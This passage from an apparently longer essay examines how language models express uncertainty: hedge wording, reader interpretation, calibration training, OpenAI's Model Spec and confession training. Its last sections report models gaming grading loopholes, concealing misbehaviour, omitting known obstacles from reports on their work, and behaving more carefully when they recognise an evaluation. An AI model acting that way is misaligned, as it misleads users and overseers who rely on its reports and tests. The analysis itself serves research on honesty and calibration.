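R-Tuning also adds expressions of uncertainty to training answers, but its main version checks each answer against the correct one. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning doesn't require correct answers, so developers could apply it to subjects for which no one has compiled them. But without them, it can't teach a model to express uncertainty about an error it makes consistently. It also doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. If asked for a stranger's birthday, a model that followed the method perfectly would still give a random date with a very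 strong hedge, although "I don't know" would be shorter and more useful.

A hedge is most informative if the model uses it consistently. "Probably" helps little if the model uses it at 90% confidence in answers about films and at 40% in answers about medicine. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a language model extract each hedge without the facts around it, so that the phrase would fit any topic. The instructions exclude phrases that refer to sources, such as historical records. Excluding them makes sense when comparing topics, but in ordinary prose "some records suggest" can be the only sign of doubt.

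These results don't directly show whether a model trained to state its confidence as a number also hedges better in prose. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with a binary reward and another with RLCR, asking both for ordinary explanations in prompts that don't mention confidence, and comparing how well their hedges predict which claims are false. RLCR's gains on unfamiliar datasets make some transfer plausible, but the model still had to state a number in those tests. LoVeC's confidence ratings for each sentence are closer to ordinary writing but also require a special format.

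### How readers interpret hedges

Well-chosen hedges help only if readers understand them roughly as intended. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), people rated how confident various sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. These are six of the sentences, each with five ratings:

| Wording | Average rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that..." | 90 | 85–95 |
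| Plain statement | 78 | 70–85 |
| "The general consensus is that..." | 70 | 60–80 |
| "I would say..." | 62 | 55–70 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been..." | 55 | 45–65 |
| "I cannot confirm..." | 35 | 25–45 |

Six examples are too few to show what each phrase means to people in general, and the sentences were about different facts. Still, the phrases ranked in the expected order, and the plain statement sounded more confident than four of the five alternatives. A model that plainly states something it has a 50% chance of getting right overstates its confidence by nearly 30 points, even without emphatic words.

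Leaving out a hedge adds much more error than disagreement about what the hedge means. People disagreed by up to 20 points about the same sentence, which may be a reason to prefer numbers, but the effect on accuracy is small. Suppose an answer has a 55% chance of being right. If readers interpret "If I recall correctly" as these five people did, their differences add 0.005 to the average Brier score. If they read the answer as a plain statement and rate it as the five people rated plain statements, this adds about 0.054, more than ten times as much.

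The study also introduced a small model that converts hedged wording into a confidence score. Most of the language models tested conveyed their confidence poorly through wording. Careful prompting made them much better at this, and fine-tuning improved them further. The improvement from prompting suggests that models can hedge more informatively than they do by default.

Readers do act on hedges, as Zhou and colleagues found. If people relied on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, as in that experiment, the effect of 30 hedges in 100 answers, 70 of them right, would depend almost entirely on where the model put them:

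| Hedges | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 |
| 30, placed at random | 46 | 20 |
| 30, on the wrong answers | 63 | 3 |

When a model hedges at random, readers give up 17 right answers to avoid 7 wrong ones, whereas hedging only on wrong answers lets them avoid 24 wrong answers without giving up any right ones. This is an idealised case, but human listeners in LACIE showed the same pattern, accepting far fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. Training a model to hedge more often without making it better at choosing where to hedge could leave its readers worse off.

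### Acting on stated confidence

Sometimes a model has to decide for itself whether to answer, for example when it works through a task without a person checking each step. If it is 60% sure of a drug dose and an error would lose nine times what a correct answer gains, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, so it should abstain or ask someone. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models often answer in such cases. Training a model to state its confidence accurately doesn't ensure that it will act on that confidence.

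Wu and colleagues' solution in their mathematics experiments was to have a program compare the confidence with the threshold. This requires a numerical confidence, which ordinary prose lacks, but a converter like the one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* could estimate one from the wording. If a medical product required 90% confidence, a program could flag any claim hedged with a phrase like "If I recall correctly" for a doctor to check. It would miss every error the model stated without hedging, so it would be only as reliable as the model's hedging.

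### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, a ranking that Kalai and colleagues cite. Any error penalty above zero is compatible with this ranking, so a model could follow it while answering at 1% confidence or while refusing to answer below 99%.

The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked hedged answers in the same order that Schulman had proposed for a training reward a year earlier. That ranking didn't assign points, so it doesn't determine when a model should hedge.

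OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes such as an incorrect medication dose. It also states that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidelines. Because the Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, measurements such as cMFG are better evidence of the answers users get.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also removed much of the document's detailed style guidance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of the new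 examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases. Deciding whether to hedge, abstain or answer is often one of those hard cases.

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. After its main response, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and its content doesn't affect the reward for the main response.

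Rewarding honest confessions gives a model a reason to admit that it guessed, but doesn't remove its reason to guess. Suppose the main response earns 1 point only if it is correct, and an honest confession earns another point. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 1.3 points if it guesses and admits it, 1 point if it abstains and reports that honestly, and 0.3 points if it guesses and conceals the fact, so guessing and then confessing scores highest. The confession gives developers a record of the guess, but a user who sees only the main response is no better informed than before.

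OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls its confession method an early proof of concept. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 and tested whether it hallucinated, ignored instructions, pursued hidden agendas or exploited loopholes in grading. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. It often confessed to things it had concealed in its main response.

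A confession can report only what the model has noticed, so a model that believes a false answer can honestly report that nothing went wrong. Honesty is also hard to judge because, when a model reports no problems, that report can be as hard to verify as the answer itself. Telling the truth may be easiest for a model that can't predict which lies would succeed, but a more capable model might be able to predict this.

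Models can also leave out problems when they report on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

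The system card, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the obstacles as known. Omitting them is therefore different from guessing a birthday, where the model lacks the fact, and better calibration about facts might not prevent such omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate the caution that users see.
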